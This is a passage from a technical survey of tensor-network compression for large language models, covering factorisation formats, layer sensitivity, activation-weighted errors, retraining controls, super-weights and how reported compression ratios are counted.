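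They conclude that compressing attention alone preserves perplexity but saves little storage, while compressing feed-forward blocks saves more but sharply reduces quality. That is true layer by layer, but their detailed results look different if we compare runs that save the same amount of storage. The table gives perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, before any retraining. The original models score 11.71 (GPT-J) and 6.63 (LLaMA 2 7B).

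| Model | Storage saved | Attention only, Tucker | Feed-forward only, tensor train |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4.6% | 13.79 (4 layers) | 13.59 (2 layers) |
| GPT-J | 6.9% | 16.04 (6 layers) | 15.54 (3 layers) |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 6.1% | 9.07 (6 layers) | 8.33 (3 layers) |

For the same saving, factorising feed-forward blocks did slightly less damage than factorising attention, because it touched half as many layers. Attention is the safer target only when the required saving is very small. The two targets were factorised in different formats, so we can't infer from this comparison how a Tucker decomposition would perform on feed-forward weights.

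The rows of an embedding table follow the numbering of the vocabulary, so neighbouring rows need not resemble each other. TensorGPT avoids relying on row order by giving each token's row its own small tensor train. Tarasov and colleagues calculate that four cores per row would shrink LLaMA-3-8B's input table by a factor of 128 at bond dimension 1 and 12.8 at bond dimension 4. Looking up a token then requires multiplying its cores together instead of reading a row. Lu's results for GPT-2 cast doubt on whether such small bond dimensions preserve enough of each row. In models as large as LLaMA-3-8B, leaving the embeddings dense gives up little compression anyway.

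### Stacked experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward weights have a natural extra index, the expert. TD-MoE stacks the corresponding matrices of all experts in a layer into a tensor indexed by expert, input and output. It then applies a Tucker decomposition to this tensor. Shortening the expert index means assuming that the experts are mixtures of a smaller number of "meta-experts".

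Zagitov and colleagues tested this assumption on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weights model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They compared two ways of spending the same budget:

| | Expert rank | Input rank | Output rank | Numbers for 32 matrices of 2,880 × 2,880 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | – | 265.4 million |
| Keep every expert direction | 32 | 1,720 | 2,664 | 159.3 million |
| Compress the experts too | 20 | 2,496 | 2,880 | 159.3 million |

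With an expert rank of 32, each expert keeps its own matrix but is limited to input and output directions that all experts share. With a rank of 20, the shared directions are almost complete, but the 32 experts are weighted sums of only 20 matrices. The rank of 32 gave better accuracy on every benchmark. At least in this model, the experts differ from each other more than they differ in which inputs they use.

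Singular values from another model support the same conclusion. Zagitov and colleagues examined the up projections in one middle layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and found that the singular values along the expert index fall roughly as i^−0.04. The last would then be 82% as large as the first. Keeping half of the expert directions would discard about 47% of the sum of squares, close to what we would expect if the experts had nothing in common. The values fall faster along the input index, as i^−0.19, so that index is the better one to truncate. Stacking weights along meaningful indices therefore does not guarantee redundancy. In the same study, MoBE, a matrix method that also shares weights between experts, did better than TD-MoE.

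Perplexity is a misleading guide to choosing ranks for GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI built the model around a special chat format, and the uncompressed model has a perplexity of 503.9 on the plain text of WikiText-2. Compressing more layers with TD-MoE steadily lowered this figure, so choosing ranks by perplexity would have favoured more compression. Zagitov and colleagues therefore relied on task accuracy for this model.

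### Which layers to leave alone

The simplest way to measure a layer's sensitivity is to factorise that layer, leave the rest of the model dense and record the change in perplexity. Zagitov and colleagues did this for all 32 layers of LLaMA 2 7B. The earliest layers were by far the most fragile. Factorising attention in the first layer caused very large jumps in perplexity, with both Tucker and a separate tensor train per head. Tensor trains in the feed-forward blocks were most unstable in the first two layers. In later layers, factorising attention usually kept perplexity close to the original, while factorising feed-forward blocks became more damaging again towards the end of the network.

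In some early layers, a low-rank or tensor approximation did more harm than removing the layer. This is possible because a badly approximated layer adds wrong values to the residual stream, where a removed layer would add nothing. A matrix in one of these early layers of LLaMA 2 7B also contains a "super-weight", a single weight on which the model depends heavily.

Mixture-of-experts models may have a similar weakness in their early layers. Zagitov and colleagues cite work on Qwen3-30B-A3B in which removing three experts in layers 1 to 3 raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing other experts at random had little effect. Although this evidence comes from pruning, it is a good reason to keep the first few layers dense when factorising experts too.

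Sensitivities measured one layer at a time don't add up to the damage from compressing several layers together. Converting all attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-J's layer 14 to tensor-train form raised C4 perplexity by 8%, from 11.71 to 12.59. Adding layers 15, 16, 17 and 18 in turn raised it by a further 23%, 23%, 26% and 26%. Each of these layers receives a residual stream distorted by earlier approximations. A sensible plan is to rank layers by their individual sensitivity, then compress them one by one, measuring the whole model's performance each time.

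### Setting the ranks

A uniform rank is easy to apply and report, but it wastes storage on matrices that could be compressed further. A fixed error tolerance is a small improvement, because TT-SVD then gives larger bonds to matrices whose singular values fall slowly. However, it allows the same error, say 10%, in the first layer as in the sixteenth, even when an error in the first does more harm. In principle, a better method is to give each additional unit of rank to the matrix where it most reduces the error weighted by the layer's measured sensitivity. Several methods for ordinary low-rank factorisation allocate ranks in roughly this way. The search is harder for tensor trains because every matrix has several bonds and many possible splits.

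Training can also determine the ranks. CoMERA, a method for training tensor-train models from scratch, places a diagonal matrix between each pair of neighbouring cores and penalises model size. When a diagonal entry reaches zero, the matching slices of both cores can be removed. Tarasov and colleagues list several such schemes but conclude that no generally applicable one exists yet.

Another improvement is to change what counts as an error. TT-SVD minimises the error in the weights, yet an error matters only to the extent that inputs reach it. If one entry of the input is usually around 10 and another around 0.1, then an error of 0.1 in a weight on the first entry changes the output by about 1, while an error ten times larger on the second changes it by only 0.1. Activation-weighted methods run some sample text through the original model, record the inputs x to each matrix, and minimise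 the average squared error in the output:

E‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² = ‖(W − Ŵ)C^½‖_F²

where C is the average of xxᵀ. For a low-rank factorisation this has an exact solution. Truncate the SVD of WC^½, then multiply the result by the inverse of C^½, which doesn't raise its rank.

The same trick fails for a tensor train, because multiplying a chain by a dense 4,096 × 4,096 matrix generally increases its bond dimensions. Instead, we can fit the cores to the weighted error directly, one at a time, since each step is still a least-squares problem. We can also use only the diagonal of C, which accounts for the size of each input entry but ignores correlations, and store the 4,096 scale factors separately. Either way, the sample text has to resemble the model's real use. If it contains no legal German or Python code, directions that only those inputs would activate look unimportant.

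*LatentLLM* (2025) combines activation weighting with joint factorisation of matrices that act together: query with key, value with output, and up with down. An attention score depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so joint factorisation can use an error in one to partly offset an error in the other. The method needs sample text but no retraining. Tarasov and colleagues report that, in tests on the OPT family of models, it outperformed activation-aware methods without tensor structure.

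A third approach stores part of the error. *Saten* (2025) builds a tensor train with TT-SVD, then adds a sparse matrix containing the most important entries of the remaining error. According to its introduction, nobody had yet reported successful low-rank tensor compression of a pretrained language model, and it presents this method as a remedy. Zagitov and colleagues tried a related idea, setting aside the largest or most strongly activated weights before factorising the rest. They kept at most one weight in a million, or 67 in a matrix with 67 million entries. This substantially reduced the damage from compressing whole layers of GPT-J, but made almost no difference on LLaMA 2 7B.

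### Minima: automating the choices

*Minima* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) describes a commercial pipeline that makes most of these decisions with a small neural network. The pipeline divides each weight matrix of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, into patches. It tries different formats and ranks on a limited number of patches and measures the effect on the layer's output or on perplexity. A convolutional network then learns to predict the sensitivity of the remaining patches from easily computed statistics such as singular values, sparsity and position in the model. The network also outputs a recommended rank and one of three formats: Tucker, tensor train, or tensor ring, which is a tensor train whose two ends are joined by an extra bond.

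Producing a plan for the whole model typically takes about 20 minutes. The resulting plans compress feed-forward and attention matrices in the middle layers heavily and leave the embeddings and the most fragile projections almost untouched, which agrees with the layer-by-layer measurements on LLaMA 2 7B. After a few thousand steps of retraining, Kozyrev and Maiboroda report these results:

- 35–40% fewer parameters, and peak memory of 40 GiB instead of 64 GiB with a context of 8,000 tokens
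- perplexity at most about 3% higher, and benchmark accuracy within one percentage point of the original
- about 50 tokens per second instead of 40 from compression and custom software, and 75 after adding a small draft model that proposes tokens for the main model to check

The last step, speculative decoding, also speeds up uncompressed models, so only the increase from 40 to 50 is due to the compression. Kozyrev and Maiboroda also state that learned sensitivities allowed more compression than uniform ranks and that mixing formats worked better than any single format. Those findings support choosing ranks and formats patch by patch, but they come from one model and from the company that sells the method.

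A reduction of 35–40% is much smaller than the factors of 240 or 400 for single layers, but it is much more relevant to someone running a model. The quality figures also need qualifying, because the compressed model was retrained on a small set of downstream tasks as well as ordinary text, while the original model was evaluated as released, without that training.

### What retraining does

Retraining can update the cores directly, which keeps the model at its compressed size. Each core is an ordinary array of parameters, so standard software can compute the gradients. Kozyrev and Maiboroda train this way, with fixed ranks and an optional distillation term that rewards matching the original model's outputs. Multiverse Computing's CompactifAI also retrains its tensor trains on general text, for less than one pass through the data.

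*Enabling Lightweight Fine-tuning for Pre-trained Language Model Compression based on Matrix Product Operators* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) described an early method that trained only part of each chain. It kept the large middle core, called the central tensor, fixed and fine-tuned the small cores around it, called auxiliary tensors. This cut the number of trainable parameters by 91% on average. In the three-core example in the previous section, the auxiliary tensors would be the two outer cores, which contain 51,200 numbers, only 2% of the total, but changing either one affects the whole matrix.

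The third option is to freeze the layer and train an adapter, most commonly LoRA, which adds a product of two thin matrices to the layer. The adapter usually has to stay separate, because a low-rank matrix can have large bonds when written as a chain, so merging it could undo the compression. Zagitov and colleagues froze the factorised weights and trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on WikiText-2 for only 100 steps. They describe the result as a lower bound on what retraining can recover.

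Their results for GPT-J with five layers in tensor-train form, a saving of 17%, show what such a light repair can and can't do:

| | Original | Factorised | Factorised and repaired | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 8.86 | 29.39 | 12.16 | 84% |
| C4 perplexity | 11.71 | 30.22 | 20.33 | 53% |
| Average accuracy, five tasks | 50.5% | 39.7% | 45.2% | 51% |

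On WikiText-2, factorisation added 20.53 to the perplexity and repair removed 17.23 of that, or 84%. On C4, factorisation added 18.51 and repair removed 9.89, or 53%. The adapters had trained on WikiText-2, so the 84% reflects both recovery of the model's general ability and adaptation to Wikipedia's style and formatting. The C4 figure and the task accuracies are closer measures of general recovery, and they agree with each other. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss that training minimises, so large values dominate these percentages. In terms of the loss itself, repair reversed 74% of the increase on WikiText-2 and 42% on C4.

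The two effects are easier to distinguish when there is little damage to repair. With only layer 14 of GPT-J in tensor-train form, the same training improved WikiText-2 perplexity from 9.62 to 8.93 but worsened C4 perplexity from 12.59 to 13.74. With a second layer compressed, training improved C4 perplexity too, from 15.50 to 13.82. Training on a narrow corpus seems to worsen perplexity on other text by a roughly constant amount, so the model improves there only if it had more than that to regain. In the five-layer run, the activations were further from the original model's after repair than before, so lower perplexity doesn't mean that the model has returned to its earlier state.

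### The control that retraining needs

Scores after retraining can mislead, and LLaMA 2 7B is the clearest example. After its layer 16 attention was compressed by a factor of 240 and the model was retrained on WikiText-2, its perplexity on that dataset was 5.06, better than the original's 5.12. On C4, its perplexity was 6.91, worse than the original's 6.63 and slightly worse than the 6.87 it had before retraining. The improvement on WikiText-2 came from training on that dataset.

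The fair comparison is with the original model after the same training:

| | As released or truncated | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | B |
| Factorised model | C | D |

Comparing C with A measures the damage from truncation, and comparing B with A measures the effect of the training data alone. The damage that remains after retraining is the difference between D and B. Vendors and papers usually compare D with A, which subtracts the benefit of new data from the damage done by compression. Zagitov and colleagues report the original models only without adapters, so their results also lack B. If adapters lowered the original GPT-J's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.86 to 8.00, the remaining damage in the five-layer example would be 4.16 points rather than 3.30. For LLaMA 2 7B, any value of B below 5.06 would turn the apparent gain into a loss.

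Retraining the original model as a control takes little compute when the retraining is light, because it only requires running the same script on one more model. The control should use the same data, number of steps and adapter size, but its learning rate should be tuned separately, because a damaged model may tolerate a higher rate than an intact one. Retraining by distillation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The target is then the original's own output instead of new text, so the original has almost nothing to learn from it. However, the factorised model still matches the original best on the kind of text used for distillation.

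If the original can't be retrained, the next best check is to test the compressed model on text and tasks unlike its retraining data. Vendors should therefore disclose that data. A model retrained on a mixture that includes benchmark-style questions may score within a point of the original on similar questions, and an outside evaluator can't tell how much of that score comes from recovering abilities lost in compression.

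## Why a small error in the weights can change the model a great deal

TT-SVD limits the Frobenius error, which counts errors in all entries of the matrix equally. But the error passed to the next layer is the error in the matrix's output for a particular input. A factorised matrix can have a small Frobenius error and a large output error, depending on which inputs the model feeds it.

### The same Frobenius error can have different effects

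Let E = Ŵ − W be the error when Ŵ approximates a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, and suppose E has Frobenius norm 1. If all of the error lies in one direction, E has one singular value of 1 and the rest are zero. If the error is spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, every singular value is 1/64, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. The operator norm is the largest singular value, so it is 1 in the first case and 1/64 in the second.

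| Size of the output error for a unit input | Error in one direction | Error spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Input along the worst direction | 1 | 1/64 |
| Input at right angles to that direction | 0 | 1/64 |
| Root mean square over random inputs | 1/64 | 1/64 |

The last row holds for any error matrix with this Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm would be the right quantity to minimise if inputs pointed in all directions equally often. The operator norm describes only the worst input. Neither norm is enough to predict the damage, because an error concentrated in one direction is harmless if activations have no component in that direction, and 64 times worse than a spread-out error if they lie along it.

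Activations strongly favour some directions. *Activation-Aware Weight Tensorization* (Beatini, Maronese and Rodolà, 2026) measured how the entries of the inputs to weight matrices vary together in three language models. The diagonal of the covariance matrix held 3% of the matrix's sum of squares in Llama 3.1 8B, 14% in Ministral 8B and 21% in Qwen2.5 7B. It would hold 100% if the input entries varied independently. For an input with 4,096 entries, a share of 3% would limit the activations to the equivalent of about 130 equally strong directions.

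### The argument from operator norms

Zagitov and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains why tensor formats did poorly in their experiments. They note that reshaping a matrix into a tensor moves its entries without changing them, so the Frobenius norm stays the same. But the operator norm depends on how the entries are arranged in rows and columns, and a tensor with three or more indices has no such arrangement.

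The nearest equivalent of the operator norm for a tensor is the injective norm, the largest value obtainable by multiplying the tensor by one unit vector for each index and summing. For a matrix, the two norms are the same. With more than two indices, the injective norm covers only inputs and outputs that are products of short vectors, and an activation need not have that form. Zagitov and colleagues state that the operator norm of an m × n matrix is between 1 and √min(m, n) times the injective norm of its tensor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the two could differ by a factor of up to 64. They conclude that the Eckart–Young theorem has no tensor counterpart, so a truncation that is nearly optimal in the Frobenius norm may be far from optimal in the operator norm.

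Neither limit of this range holds in general. The lower limit requires a separate index for every row digit and every column digit, and even then the upper limit can fail. For example, let u be a unit vector with 4,096 entries, indexed by twelve binary digits. Its entries are zero where the index has an odd number of 1s. The others all have the same size, and are positive where the number of 1s is a multiple of four and negative elsewhere. The matrix uuᵀ has an operator norm of 1 and an injective norm of 1/2,048, so the ratio is 2,048. The tensor trains in these experiments pair each row digit with a column digit, so the lower limit can fail too. The identity matrix has an operator norm of 1, but its paired tensor has an injective norm of 64, so the ratio is 1/64. The two norms do differ, as the argument requires, but either can be larger.

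The second part of the argument concerns how quickly singular values fall. Suppose we keep the k largest singular values of an unfolded tensor. The smallest operator error that any rank-k approximation can have is the next singular value, σ_{k+1}. For a truncated tensor with d indices, Zagitov and colleagues derive

‖error‖₂ / σ_{k+1} ≤ √d · √(1 + Σ_{i>k+1} (σ_i / σ_{k+1})²)

The second root is the Frobenius norm of what the best rank-k truncation drops, divided by σ_{k+1}. If the singular values fall slowly, the sum under the root has many terms close to 1 and the bound is large. If they fall as i^−α and k is held fixed, the bound grows with the matrix dimension N as N^(1/2−α) when α < 1/2, but stays below a fixed limit as N grows when α > 1/2.

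They then fitted α to the stacked experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell gives the value for the gate projection, then the up projection:

| Layer | Expert index | Output index | Input index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160, 0.187 | 0.075, 0.062 | 0.402, 0.358 |
| 12 | 0.047, 0.040 | 0.050, 0.045 | 0.197, 0.190 |
| 24 | 0.039, 0.025 | 0.053, 0.046 | 0.202, 0.195 |
| 47 | 0.052, 0.048 | 0.051, 0.051 | 0.142, 0.134 |

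All 24 exponents are below 1/2, most of them far below. They come from one mixture-of-experts model, and Zagitov and colleagues caution that dense layers may differ.

### How much the bound proves

Zagitov and colleagues acknowledge that their upper bounds on the error are not tight, and describe them as sufficient conditions for the failures they observed. "Sufficient" is too strong, because the upper bound can be large even when the actual error is small.

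We can test the bound on the truncated SVD of an ordinary matrix, where the operator error is exactly σ_{k+1} and the true ratio is therefore always 1. The table shows the same reasoning applied to this case, without the factor √d, for N = 4,096 and k = 1,024.

| α | Relative Frobenius error | Ratio the bound allows | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 53 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 47 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 38 | 1 |
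| 1 | 2% | 28 | 1 |

The bound is loose because its derivation replaces the operator norm of the error with the Frobenius norm. The two are equal only when the whole error lies in one direction. When singular values fall slowly, SVD truncation spreads the error over thousands of directions. A tensor truncation may concentrate its error more than SVD truncation does, but the bound doesn't show that it will.

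The exponent α also affects the bound less than you might expect from the threshold at 1/2. At a fixed compression ratio, k is a fixed fraction of N, and the allowed ratio rises only from 28 to 53 as α drops from 1 to 0.05. The Frobenius error, however, rises from 2% to 84%. Slow decay is a serious obstacle because truncation then drops most of the matrix.

The bound also applies to an unfolded tensor, which is not always the matrix that multiplies the activations. For stacked experts, it still limits each expert's error, because unfolding along the input index places the experts' matrices side by side, and no block can have a larger operator norm than the whole matrix. For a tensor train with paired digits, unfolding mixes rows and columns, so the bound does not directly limit the layer's operator error.

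The experiments support the conclusion better than the bound does. Tensor trains raised perplexity sharply, and runs with higher perplexity also showed more drift in the residual stream. These results show that the factorised layers did damage, but not that operator error caused it. To test that, an evaluator would have to measure the operator error of each layer and compare it with the rise in perplexity. Operator error is easy to measure by multiplying a random vector repeatedly by the error matrix E and then by its transpose, rescaling each time, until the vector converges on the direction that E stretches most.

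### Whether weighting by activations answers the objection

The algebra suggests that reweighting the Frobenius error can fix some of these failures, although Zagitov and colleagues claim it cannot. The activation-weighted error from the previous section is itself a Frobenius norm, and *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) notes that truncating the SVD of the weighted matrix is provably optimal for ordinary low-rank factorisation. Weighting corrects for the directions that activations usually take, but it can't protect a rare input that contributes almost nothing to the average.

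Beatini and colleagues tested the simpler diagonal weighting, which scales each column of W by the typical size of its input entry before factorising. They applied it to tensor trains and to tree tensor networks, which join the cores in a branching hierarchy instead of a chain.

They also checked which error predicts damage. They replaced one matrix at a time and computed the rank correlation between changes in each error and changes in WikiText perplexity:

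| Model | Query and key: output error | Query and key: weight error | Feed-forward: output error | Feed-forward: weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | −0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.79 | −0.30 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40 | −0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Output error is a useful guide to perplexity for queries and keys, but weight error is not. Neither is a strong guide for feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the parameters. In one test, strong weighting reduced the reported weight error by 41%, even though unweighted factorisation already aims to minimise that error. The reported weight errors may therefore have been measured on the rescaled matrix instead of the original, which would also affect the correlations.

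Compressing one matrix of Llama 3.1 8B fourfold raised average perplexity from 8.64 to 8.90 without weighting and to 8.85 with it. Across the three models, at twofold to sixfold compression, weighting removed 12–35% of the increase. For the Llama matrix, standard truncated SVD did better at the same size, with a perplexity of 8.81.

When Beatini and colleagues compressed several matrices together, weighting removed 27–60% of the increase in perplexity. When they compressed all seven matrices in each of the last two layers sixfold, weighting lowered perplexity by 11.71 points. If that was at most 60% of the increase, at least 7.8 points remained, so perplexity was still nearly double the original model's with two of the 32 layers compressed.

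A Tucker decomposition can use the full weighting matrix C^½, including correlations between input entries, because it leaves the input position as a single index whose factor matrix can absorb the weighting without increasing the rank. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to factorise the query, key and value slices of each layer together. It compresses the layers in order and recomputes the typical inputs after each one. The table gives WikiText-2 perplexity with attention weights reduced to 20% of their storage and no retraining.

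| Model | Original | Full method | No activation weighting | Inputs not updated | Separate weighted SVDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.32 | 7.33 | 13.19 | 13.24 | 12.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.14 | 10.44 | 20.56 | 33.65 | 19.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 | 12.55 | 221.15 | 21.36 | 150.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.00 | 10.70 | 32.28 | 59.68 | 23.66 |

Removing the weighting raised perplexity by 80% to 1,662%. At 60% of the original storage, it raised perplexity by at most 12%, so the choice of error measure matters most when compression is strong. Chen and colleagues used WikiText-2 training text to measure the typical inputs, which favours the weighted versions when the test text comes from the same source. Still, these differences are strong evidence that reweighting can help.

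The fifth column shows the drawback of relying on the original model's activations. Once earlier layers have changed, a later layer receives different inputs, so a weighting based on the original inputs protects the wrong directions. *AA-SVD* (2026) makes the same criticism of many activation-aware SVD methods.

The last column is evidence that a tensor format can beat separate matrix factorisations even when both use activation weighting. Part of that advantage comes from also reweighting the heads. Chen and colleagues divide each head's error by the size of that head's weights, because a few heads with large weights can otherwise dominate the sum of squared errors. Without this step, perplexity on Llama-3-8B rises to 19.77, slightly worse than with separate SVDs. The result also covers only attention, and cutting Llama-3-8B's attention weights by 80% removes just 13% of the model.

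Weighting can also change how quickly singular values fall, so exponents fitted to raw weights may overstate how hard the weights are to compress. In *SigmaScale*, Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues (2026) learned scale factors for the rows and columns of weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The scaling lowered the matrices' effective rank, and the reduction correlated strongly with the compression loss. Nobody has yet shown a comparable improvement for tensor trains in feed-forward blocks. For those, the best evidence against a fixed barrier to compression is Minima, whose mixed tensor formats kept perplexity within about 3% of the original, but only after retraining.

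### A single weight the model depends on

Super-weights are the extreme case of a small weight error with a large effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one such weight in the original Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and C4 perplexity rose from 7.08 to 764. When they instead removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, some of them larger than the super-weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 7.57.

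In LLaMA 2 7B, the super-weight is in row 2,533 and column 7,890 of the second layer's down projection. For a few tokens, the input at position 7,890 is extremely large. The super-weight multiplies this input and adds an even larger value to position 2,533 of the residual stream, where it stays until a layer near the end cancels it. In Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues removed the super-weight but restored the large value it produces. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

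Such a weight contributes little to the Frobenius norm. The down projection has 45 million entries. If the super-weight were 100 times larger than a typical entry, its square would be 0.02% of the sum of squares. Deleting it would therefore cause a relative Frobenius error of only 1.5%, far below the errors of ordinary truncation.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights at published super-weight positions. In OLMo-7B, this raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they removed the largest-magnitude weights and found no measurable effect, but those models may still have super weights elsewhere. An evaluator can find them more reliably by looking for spikes in the inputs and outputs of the down projections than by weight magnitude alone.

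### The rank needed to restore important weights

Zagitov and colleagues tested whether low-rank truncation keeps the super-weight of LLaMA 2 7B. They first used HASSLE-free, a method that splits a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part, to select a wider set of important weights in the same down projection. This decomposition recovered 95% of the original activation magnitude. They then applied ordinary SVD truncation at increasing ranks and recorded the rank at which the selected weights returned to their original values.

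Preserving the super-weight required a rank of at least 1,500, and preserving all the important weights required nearly the full rank of 4,096. At rank 1,500, the two factors hold 22.7 million numbers, half as many as this 4,096 × 11,008 matrix. Above rank 2,985, they hold more numbers than the matrix, so by this test, no truncation that saves space would preserve all the important weights.

The same test on layer 17, which has no known super-weight, gave a similar result. Recovery of the largest weights improved steadily as rank increased, but weights selected for their importance to activations stayed well short of full recovery until the rank was nearly full. The difficulty is therefore not specific to one unusual weight. However, the published formula for selecting the second group divides each weight by the size of its input, whereas the formula in the sparse-correction experiment multiplies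 by it. Dividing would favour weights on the smallest inputs. The division may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the test tracked the wrong weights.

A factorisation can also preserve the layer's output without restoring every important weight, because errors in different weights can cancel. The experiment truncated an unweighted SVD, which minimises Frobenius error, so other rank-1,500 factorisations may keep weights that this one discards. Weighting the columns by their inputs would make column 7,890 much larger, so truncation should retain the super-weight at a lower rank.

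Whether critical directions lie deep in the spectrum, as Zagitov and colleagues conclude, depends on which matrix we examine. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) studied how the gate, up and down projections of LLaMA 2 7B together produce the large activations. For the affected positions in the residual stream, the combined effect has one dominant direction, with an eigenvalue orders of magnitude above the rest. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) likewise traces tokens with unusually large activations to the leading singular vector of a matrix that approximates the relevant modules. A direction can therefore be weak in the down projection alone and dominant in the feed-forward block as a whole. An approximation of the whole block could keep such a direction with few parameters, while truncating each matrix separately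 may discard it.

This fragility also depends on how the model was built. Sun and colleagues found that changing the normalisation design can suppress the large activations without harming language modelling. Someone compressing a finished model can't change that design, so they have to protect the weights the model depends on.

### Storing a few weights exactly

The sparse correction that Zagitov and colleagues tried helped GPT-J but barely changed LLaMA 2 7B, where it stored at most about 45 entries of each down projection exactly. The LLaMA 2 7B result shows that the harmful part of the error in the middle and later layers isn't limited to a few dozen entries. It doesn't show that storing a super-weight is useless, because those runs compressed layers 16 to 23, and the super-weight is in layer 1 (counting from zero), which stayed dense. Storing the super-weight exactly takes almost no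 extra memory. Yu and colleagues found that preserving it helped under quantisation, although that is indirect evidence for tensor networks.

*Saten* stores a far larger sparse part, 5% or 50% of the entries of each linear layer, and fine-tunes the result. Its results on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.24 billion parameters, can be compared with those of tensor trains alone. The last four columns show accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tasks.

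| Version | Parameters | BoolQ | CB | WSC | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.24 billion | 66.5% | 87.5% | 63.5% | 65% |
| Tensor train | 0.93 billion | 64.8% | 58.9% | 50.0% | 55% |
| Tensor train + 50% sparse | 0.78 billion | 66.3% | 91.1% | 64.4% | 65% |
| Tensor train | 0.53 billion | 62.1% | 51.8% | 42.3% | 51% |
| Tensor train + 5% sparse | 0.38 billion | 67.0% | 71.4% | 57.7% | 52% |

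The sparse part improved accuracy on every task while using fewer parameters, though the exact differences are uncertain because CB, WSC and COPA have only about 50 to 100 test questions each. The parameter counts leave out the positions of the stored entries. A map with one bit per entry would take up another 6% of the storage used by the original 16-bit weights, more than the 5% taken up by the stored entries themselves.

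In the 50% version, the tensor train has 13% as many parameters as the original linear weights. The sparse matrix has nearly four times as many as the tensor train, because it stores a correction for half of all entries. This version matches the original model on these tasks mainly because of those corrections, which makes it closer to pruning than to tensor-network compression.

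## Counting the memory and time saved, and comparing with other methods

Published compression ratios for tensor networks range from about 1.2 to more than 700,000. Much of that range comes from differences in what people count. A ratio may cover a single layer or a whole model, and it may compare parameter counts or bytes. A ratio in bytes also depends on the precision of the original file and on any added quantisation.

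### One layer or the whole model

If a fraction f of a model's weights becomes c times smaller and the rest stays the same, the whole model becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/c)

times smaller. Even an enormous c can't push this above 1/(1 − f).

Novikov and colleagues encountered this limit in 2015. In VGG-16, one of the image classifiers they used, the largest layer held about 103 million of the 138 million weights. They factorised this layer at three bond dimensions, and in another run they factorised the next-largest layer as well. The last column gives the top-5 error rate.

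| Bond dimension | Factorised layers smaller by | Network smaller by | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 11.2% |
| 4 | 50,972 | 3.9 | 11.2% |
| 2 | 194,622 | 3.9 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 713,614 | 3.9 | 12.8% |
| 4, two layers | 37,732 | 7.4 | 12.3% |

Reducing the bond dimension from 4 to 1 made the layer's compression ratio 14 times larger, but the network's ratio stayed at 3.9 because the other 35 million weights were outside that layer. The reduction therefore added errors without a useful saving. Factorising a second layer gave a lower layer ratio but made the network almost half the size.

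The contrast between one layer's compression ratio and the whole model's saving is sharper in transformers, because they spread their weights over many layers of equal size. When Zagitov and colleagues used tensor trains to make one feed-forward block of LLaMA 2 7B 399 times smaller, they saved 2.04% of the model's weights outside the embeddings. Truncating the SVDs of the same block's matrices at rank 1,024 made it only 2.9 times smaller, yet saved 1.34%. The tensor trains' compression ratio was 137 times as high, but they saved only 1.5 times as many weights. Halving the model with tensor trains like these would require compressing 25 of its 32 feed-forward blocks. Compressing eight blocks saved 16.3% and raised C4 perplexity from 6.63 to 15.77 before any repair.

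Compressing a single layer tenfold already removes 90% of it, and a higher ratio can save at most the remaining 10%, so there is little reason to go far beyond tenfold.

### Parameters, bytes and starting precision

Tarasov and colleagues write the memory of a factorised and quantised model as

bits = n₁b₁ + n₂b₂ + … + overhead

where part k of the model holds n_k numbers at b_k bits each. Factorisation lowers the n's and quantisation lowers the b's. The overhead covers whatever else the format needs, such as the scale factors that turn 4-bit codes back into weights, or the positions of sparse entries.

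A compression ratio in bytes combines the effects of fewer parameters and lower precision, so a buyer should ask for the parameter count and the precision separately. The ratio also depends on the precision of the original model. Most people run language models at 16 bits per weight, with almost no loss compared with 32, so a vendor who measures from the 32-bit file doubles the ratio with no noticeable benefit to users. Some recent models start at even lower precision. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-20B with most of its weights at about 4 bits, so a factorised version with 16-bit cores would need nearly four times fewer parameters just to match the original's size.

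### CompactifAI on LLaMA-2 7B

The best-known case is *CompactifAI* (Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues, 2024), which replaced attention and feed-forward matrices of LLaMA-2 7B with tensor trains at a bond dimension of about 100. The resulting model had 2 billion parameters and took up 3.7 GB, 30% of the size of the 16-bit original and 15% of the 32-bit one.

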